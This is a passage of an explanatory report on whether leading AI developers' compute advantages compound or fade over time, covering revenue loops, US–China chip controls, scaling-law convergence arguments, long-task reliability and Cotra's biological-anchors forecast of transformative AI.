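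Barnett acknowledges that this count leaves out failed experiments, much of the later testing of ideas at scale, and whatever closed developers have not published. The compute used in such experiments was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, Barnett projects that in 2028 the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, which a follower can afford and which is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

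The leader's advantage probably comes from finding out which ideas still work at the largest scale. A method that looks modest in a small test may matter most in a large one, and a developer that can't run the large test won't find out. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

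### Incumbents can scale up a newcomer's idea first

If a small company finds a cheap method that beats the leaders' own, it may still have to wait one to three years for a large data center before it can scale up. An incumbent already has the chips. Once it learns how the method works, it can train a larger model in perhaps three months, before the newcomer's data center is ready.

The spread of reasoning models suggests that incumbents can copy a new technique quickly. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. Small developers often make copying easier by publishing their methods or releasing their models. An incumbent can also hire the people who had the idea.

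But the incumbent has to learn the idea in time, and a newcomer might keep it secret. A newcomer with rich backers can also rent chips, or buy enough to become an incumbent itself. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers despite the high cost of entry. A wiki summary of their work, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, mentions a new entrant that reached the top in 17 months.

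That climb would cost far more today. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a newcomer would have to match it. This barrier protects the best-equipped developers as a group but does little to keep any one of them ahead, because they copy each other as readily as they copy newcomers. It is a reason to expect a persistent lag between that group and everyone else, but not a growing one, since copying an idea doesn't give the incumbent more chips.

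### Revenue that buys more compute

Revenue could increase the leaders' compute relative to their rivals'. A better model attracts more customers, and the developer can spend their payments on chips to train an even better one. Having more customers also lowers the cost per customer, because a training run costs the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a billion. Korinek and Vipra identify economies of scale like this as a possible cause of greater market concentration.

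Anthropic's growth in 2026 is the best example so far. According to the investment firm InterCapital, the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a company filing showing that it had reached about $81 billion by the end of October.

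Until recently, investors had to pay for much of Anthropic's compute. The company earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 but spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue from customers was enough to cover this spending. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, and compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

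However, this loop doesn't necessarily favor the developer with the most compute. Anthropic probably had less than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by June 2026 Anthropic seemed to have gained an edge over its larger rival, according to Fortune (2026). The loop favors the developer whose product sells best, whether that is the leader or a challenger.

Customers may also decide that a cheaper model is good enough. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports on activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of that activity, and American developers' models for 33 percent. These figures probably overstate the threat to the leaders' income, because they measure use rather than money and, as Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude probably don't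 reach it through OpenRouter.

The riskiest step is turning revenue into chips, because developers have to order compute years before they know what they will earn. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely could not cancel. By November its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing capacity. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, well above Anthropic's current annualized revenue, and the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026).

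If it does slow, the loop could reverse, with bills for old orders taking money away from research. Anthropic would still have the right to use the chips and might be able to rent some out, as xAI did. A rival that had ordered less would be safer financially but have less compute.

As long as the loop works, it can slowly increase the follower's lag. Suppose a leader starts with ten times its follower's compute. The leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, while better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective every year for both. The compute ratio R then rises by a third each year, and the follower's effective compute grows ninefold. The lag starts at about 13 months and grows by ln(4/3) / ln 9 years, or about a month and a half, every year.

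### Hiring researchers and holding back models

Leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

This argument is in some tension with the one about experiments, because if compute is what limits research, better researchers should matter less. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts this and uses it to play down any Chinese advantage in talent. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of top-level researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because they all have to share the same compute. It concludes that having two to four times as much talent would barely matter. But if the same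 relationship holds as a power law at smaller numbers, that much extra talent would have a substantial effect, making progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can replace research compute with research labor, and reaches opposite results with two models. In the baseline model, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so a follower with enough good researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. The data on wages and research compute are too limited to determine which model is right.

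Researchers also take what they know with them when they leave. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer with much less compute. The AI Futures Project thinks such leaks are why all the big developers are within about a year of each other. Hiring can help a leader stay ahead, but each departure gives away part of the advantage.

A leader can limit what outsiders learn by holding back its strongest model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that one partner, Firefox maker Mozilla, fixed more security bugs in a month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Rivals without access can't train their own models on the withheld model's outputs, while its developer can use it for research.

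A developer that holds a model back earns less from it, because fewer people can use it, and so has less money for the next round of chips. Selling access to a few customers at a high price would recover some of the lost revenue. But if a competitor releases a comparable model, the leader has to release its own or lose business, so holding back is hard to sustain unless the lead is already large.

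### Anthropic's case for an American lead

Anthropic applies these arguments to the competition between the United States and China. It puts American models at least several months ahead and says the gap is narrow because of smuggled chips, data centers rented abroad, and distillation. If the US and its allies close these routes, it argues, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

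The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US enforces its export controls strictly, acts against distillation, and promotes American AI abroad. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American developers reach in 2028, and the lead is still growing. In the other, the loopholes stay open. Chinese developers remain a few months behind and win customers around the world with cheaper models that are good enough.

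The size of the lead is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the earlier formula, that ratio gives a lag of about 12 months, or 22 months if all algorithmic gains depend on scale. But the lag grows in Anthropic's first scenario, and a constant ratio would keep it constant. The support for a growing lag is a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. That comparison leaves out any foreign chips that Chinese companies manage to use.

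Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, and the policies would restrict their compute, make Anthropic's models harder to copy, and help it sell abroad. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, especially on distillation, where Anthropic is one of the companies making the accusation.

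This view's weakest assumption is that governments can close the loopholes in chip controls and keep them closed. The November 2026 licensing rule addresses one loophole, remote access to chips, but nobody yet knows how well it will work. Strict controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips for years before the controls began and still can't make enough advanced ones.

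### Compute in a single project

In a 2025 defense of its scenario, the AI Futures Project argued that the compute concentrated in one project matters, not the national total. It estimated that the United States had five times as much compute as China. The gap between individual companies was wider. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent.

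In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The United States has a fivefold advantage as a country, but the company's advantage over the Chinese effort is only 1.5 to 2 times. By the formula, China would lag by two to three and a half months, or by about four to six and a half if algorithmic gains depend entirely on scale. In the scenario, China is three to six months behind.

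Pooling on this scale would be hard. The government would have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers, and many of the chips are of different types and in different places. Moonshot was still renting compute overseas in late 2026, so pooling has not gone as far as the scenario assumed. Without pooling, concentration favors the United States. A Chinese developer with 1 percent of the world's compute would be about a year behind an American one with 10 to 15 percent.

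The AI Futures Project thinks the length of the American lead depends on the chip controls. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, as China learns to make its own chips. With strict enforcement that extends to chipmaking equipment, it expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond. The group thinks AI will probably begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, when China would still be short of chips. It agrees with its critics that China would be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s.

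## The view that a lead bought with compute fades

Other researchers expect extra spending to improve models less and less. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a leader whose budget grows exponentially with a "meek" developer that spends the same small sum every year. They calculate that the leader's model pulls ahead for a few years, but the gap then shrinks until it hardly matters.

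The argument depends on diminishing returns to compute. A language model's error, which researchers call loss, is high when the model gave the actual next token of a text a low probability. Gundlach and colleagues use a published scaling law, where C is training compute in FLOP:

error = 1.7 + 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

More compute cannot reduce a language model's error below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The error above 1.7, called the reducible error, falls by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. It is 0.85 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the next three tenfold increases remove 0.26, 0.18 and 0.12.

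### The gap over fifteen years

Both developers in the paper's main example start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year on a constant budget. The leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their errors is

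gap = 0.85 × (3.92⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ᵗ − 14⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ᵗ)

| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible error | Leader's reducible error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years, when both errors are falling equally fast. After that, the follower improves faster because the leader has so little reducible error left. The starting budget affects how large the gap gets but not when it peaks. If both had started with $1 million, the peak would be 0.07.

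The timing of the gap's rise and fall is much less certain than the overall pattern. With an older scaling law (exponent 0.057), the gap peaks after about ten years. The follower may also progress more slowly than the original example assumes, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that small training runs gain less from new algorithms. If the follower's algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year, Forethought's rate for small runs, while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the gap peaks at 0.30 and is still 0.09 after fifteen years. In the original example, it falls to that level after ten.

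*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose co-authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, replies that such differences delay convergence but don't prevent it. It argues that a leader can also slow its followers by keeping its best methods secret, but that they will still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops altogether.

The leader could not keep up this spending for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, far below the $200 billion in the table's last row. But the result doesn't depend on reaching that row, because the gap hardly changes when Gundlach and colleagues stop the growth in investment after five years.

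The gap in error can shrink while the follower's lag grows every year, as the lag did for the fixed-budget follower in the earlier calculation. Here the follower is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 7.2 years behind after fifteen, so the leader's lead is durable if we measure it in years. The argument is that being years behind will eventually make little difference to what the follower's model can do.

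### From prediction error to useful ability

A model's error in predicting text matters mainly if it tracks something useful, so Gundlach and colleagues related it to exam performance. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking the estimated error of existing models to their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap in exam scores again widens and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but still disappears.

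Their theoretical argument is about how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5 percent chance of a wrong verdict, the number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the gap between the models' errors. That gives 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 79 after fifteen. The models become harder to tell apart, but 79 tokens is only a short paragraph. A human would need more text than the ideal observer, but would need less of it if it tested specialized knowledge.

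Market data give mixed support to the view that a lead bought with compute fades. Researchers compared the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that scores on MMLU-Pro had converged. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

The price of running a model matters because many people want to use a good model without training one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year the same budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger. Under their scaling assumptions, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times the training compute, so users close the gap much faster than developers do. However, someone has to train those models and make them available, and a leader can refuse to release its own.

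### Small errors in long tasks

A small difference in error rate can greatly change the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 0.7 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of completing the task. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 61 percent.

If each step succeeds with probability p, a model completes half of all tasks that are ln 0.5 / ln p steps long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can handle.

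| Reliability per step | Success over 500 steps | Success over 5,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.7% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 95% | 61% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.5% | 95% | 69,314 steps |

This objection is serious, but the table probably overstates the value of a compute lead. Fogelson and colleagues reason that a model's rate of mistakes falls roughly in proportion to its reducible error. Under the scaling law above, raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would then take nearly three million times as much effective compute. A tenfold advantage would cut mistakes by only 30 percent, so if the follower completed 61 percent of 500-step tasks, the leader would complete about 70 percent.

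Models have improved at long tasks faster than this scaling law implies. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It found that the length of tasks that models complete successfully half the time was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Under the scaling law, 14-fold annual growth in effective compute should lengthen tasks only 1.5-fold a year, so falling prediction error probably explains less than half of the improvement.

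Reasoning seems to explain part of the rest. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words from the list and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best model in a comparison of sizes, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 steps. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and training them to reason fixed this but making them larger did not. When asked to do more than one step at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

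The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. In practice, a model can often check its output and try again, so one mistake need not ruin the task. The leader's advantage also lasts only if people keep wanting longer tasks done, because it eventually ends for a task of any fixed length. Over 500 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds 34 percentage points to the chance of success, but the next tenfold cut in mistakes adds only 4.

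### Abilities with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues accept that the original conclusion depends on how one measures ability. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing developer eventually goes to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Given fairly regular growth, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it rises more slowly than log log C.

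The double logarithm marks the boundary because effective compute grows exponentially. In the worked example, it grows as 14ᵗ for the leader and 3.92ᵗ for the follower. The logarithms are t ln 14 and t ln 3.92, and the gap between them widens every year. Taking logarithms again leaves a constant difference of ln (ln 14 / ln 3.92), or about 0.66. The leader therefore always keeps an advantage in anything that grows faster than log log C.

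The same ability can count as meek when measured by success on one-hour tasks and mighty when measured by the longest task a model can complete. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a projection that extends METR's trend and starts both developers at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023. By their formula, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten, but by then the leader's model can handle tasks about 200 times as long as the follower's can. They present these curves as illustrations, not forecasts.

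Chess shows how both results can matter. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, though it still has the advantage in a match against a weaker program. A software company that checks an AI system's work every few hours is like the person playing against humans, because it only needs reliable work over those hours. A company that wants to hand over larger and larger projects will keep paying for the leader's model.

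If a dangerous capability has a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a harmful procedure, cheaper training will eventually bring followers across it, and restrictions on compute can only delay this. If the danger depends on outperforming an active defender, the leader's extra compute may keep its value. In World Bank slides that share a title with the paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson notes that wide access would give better tools to both developing countries and cybercriminals.

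### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This can teach skills that the original text did not contain, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether their model of convergence applies to reinforcement learning.

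Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to test different methods on math problems. As compute increased, the success rate followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off at a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

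The ceiling depended on the method and the model. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Followers can copy a precision fix once somebody publishes it, but they need more compute to train a larger model. Some methods that looked better on small budgets did worse on large ones, so being able to run large tests is also an advantage.

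Researchers have not settled on which curve describes the gains from more compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that gains can approximate either an S-curve or a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of the fitted curves varied with the training data and the test. A straight line would preserve the leader's advantage until its success rate approached 100 percent, because each tenfold increase in compute would add the same gain.

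They also found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 tries. On one puzzle that the original model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised both figures. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to draw partly on abilities the model already has. If so, the compute used for the original training still matters.

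Gundlach and colleagues cite a model in which compute spent at answer time can replace training compute, so its returns diminish in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues add that letting a model try a problem repeatedly raises its success rate toward a limit, so followers catch up on that measure too. But they leave open what happens when a leader uses its extra compute to do more tasks instead of using more on each task. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. Each extra copy may earn less than the one before, but the scaling law for prediction error is no reason to think so.

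### The 2022 forecast that spending would hit its limits

Lohn and Musser (2022) presented an earlier version of this view to policymakers in *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They predicted that developers would run out of ways to increase compute. They extended a trend in which the compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. At constant prices, a run on that trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021 and would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027.

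Lohn and Musser also expected chip shortages. If the trend had continued, a single training run at the end of 2025 would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. A third obstacle, arguably the main one, was communication between chips, because the largest models no longer fitted on a single chip and had to be split across many. They concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and might already have done so. They advised governments to attract and train talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

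The trend did break, but spending remained the main way to advance the frontier. Training compute has since grown about fivefold a year, down from 11.5-fold. In the exam data that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute behind the top-scoring models rose roughly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Scale accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first part of their data and 88 percent in the last. A government that had followed the advice and neglected compute would have fallen behind at the frontier.

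The advice did better below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest exam score fell 50-fold over the same period, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute the gains among major developers about equally to shared progress and to individual developers' own techniques. Skilled engineers also eased the communication problem, which allowed the richest developers to spend even more on compute. The 530-billion-parameter model that Lohn and Musser used as an example ran on 4,480 chips, and the largest models now use tens of thousands.

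## The view that AI needs a brain-sized amount of compute: Cotra's biological anchors

In the arguments so far, more compute always gives a somewhat better model. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) instead estimates the particular amount of compute at which AI becomes transformative, meaning that its effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based this estimate on quantities in biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, and her median date was about 2052.

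Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, summarized the report in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. He called it the forecast he found most informative, though he thought its complexity and many uncertain assumptions were drawbacks. Cotra herself described its numbers as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that made the report public.

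### Why the brain might serve as a yardstick

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. If we knew how much computation it performs, we would have a rough idea of how much might be enough for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared brains and computers this way in the 1980s and refined the comparison in a 1998 paper. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

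Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His most detailed method counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, and each synapse carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of one signal, imitating the whole brain would take between 10¹³ and about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

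Carlsmith compared this with three other methods. The first takes the compute that machines use to imitate a brain region and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did. The second uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The third starts from how fast information moves around the brain, but it was too undeveloped to give a firm figure.

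He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The 10¹⁵ figure is therefore quite uncertain, but it is about the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100, so one chip may already be enough to *run* a brain-sized program.

The software is the expensive part because a developer has to train it. According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks Moravec's forecasts went wrong because they left out training. Cotra's report is mostly an attempt to estimate what training would cost.

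### From a brain to a model

Cotra focused on compute because it is easier to measure than ideas or data, and because it seemed to be what held AI back. Epoch AI notes in a guide to her report that many methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute. By the time of the guide, training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one well-known measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012.

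Cotra's central question is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She pictures a developer running many copies of one model. The copies might do a large share of human jobs, or the hardest parts of scientific research, and so raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

Cotra assumes such a model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person therefore goes through a thousand subjective seconds every clock second.

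Cotra set the figure of 10¹⁶ at ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain because engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra chose the low end of that range, partly because a transformative model would not need every ability that people evolved for life in the wild.

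She then estimated the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. She expected a model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second, based on human speech, reaction times and the firing rate of synapses. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below her figure for the brain's synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had 1.75 × 10¹¹, so the transformative model would be about 1,700 times as large.

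### The formula for training compute

For a model of this kind, Cotra estimates

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, about 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴.
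- K and α are constants, estimated from theory and from existing models, that determine how much training data a model of a given size needs. Her central values are about 1,700 and 0.8.

The number of data points needed is K × Pᵅ, where P is the number of parameters, and each data point lasts one horizon. With α at 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs 1.74 times as much data. Each data point also takes about twice as much compute to process, so doubling a model's size multiplies its training compute by about 3.5.

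Cotra tried the formula on a smaller goal, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model's size between that of a bee's brain and a mouse's. Under the formula, training would take about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2020 that would have cost around $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

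For the transformative model, the same constants give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. The total depends on H, and Cotra considered every value from one second to 32 years plausible. She divided this range into three categories, each spanning a factor of a thousand.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
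| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Cotra combined probability distributions for all these quantities, which gave medians 2 to 20 times lower than the simple multiplication. The horizon has a much larger effect, with her short-horizon and long-horizon medians differing by a factor of ten million.

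### How long the horizon might be

A language model gets feedback on each next-word prediction almost immediately, so its horizon is about a second. Feedback on running a company takes much longer. Cotra thought that short-horizon models could automate or greatly improve the efficiency of more than 5 percent of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory work. It was harder to tell whether they could transform the whole economy.

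Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly models learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, practiced for 400,000 subjective years, while a professional player needs a few. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method makes the same simple kind of adjustment after every example, and it had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. Cotra therefore expected developers to need meta-learning, in which training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

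Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. It may take about one generation to tell which of two similar minds learns better. If so, each data point in the training run would have to last months or years too.

But developers can shorten the horizon in several ways. People can reward behavior they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A developer can also split a long chain of reasoning into short steps and train the model on each step. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat people at games lasting about 20 minutes with a training horizon of about two minutes, largely because its quick combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

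A model may also need only a little long-horizon training, with the rest at short horizons. Suppose a fraction *q* of the training data is for skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder is for skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on, with all the data still left at thein final step used for skills with a billion-second horizon. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. Nobody knew which value was closer to the truth, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

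Later experiments make the form of Cotra's equation more credible, but we can't use them to infer the horizon for transformative AI. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports reinforcement learning experiments in which compute requirements still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models. The multiplier varied a lot between training environments, as Cotra had assumed.

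### The lifetime and evolution anchors

Cotra calls her estimates biological anchors because each one starts from a quantity in biology. The three horizon estimates start from the brain's speed. Two others start from a total amount of computation, so they need no assumption about a model's size or horizon.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, the total is

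10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, mainly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's practice to 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as what faces look like, that a model has to learn. In Christiano's comparison, artifacts also cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, a bigger gap than for energy use. Cotra thought training was more like making something than running it. She admitted the exact factor was somewhat arbitrary.

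The evolution anchor is the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed a typical population of 10²¹ animals, each about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

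Nematodes are so numerous that those alive today perform about as much computation as all living people. Cotra thought developers could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. She still left the figure at 10⁴¹, partly because she might have undercounted the computation in early animals.

### The genome anchor

The remaining estimate is based on the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes of information, far less than the brain's synapses could store. Evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, without setting each synapse separately. Perhaps developers could do something similar by training a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters to learn.

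Cotra paired this small number of parameters with a long horizon of 1 to 32 years, because a genome gets feedback only once a generation. A model with fewer parameters needs less data, so the median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, well below the long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, which would perform millions of operations with each parameter, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. The video-game example was another reason for doubt. If learning to learn new games took only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, the training run would have cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have succeeded already. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess about how much of an ordinary model's training has to use long horizons.

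### Weighing the estimates

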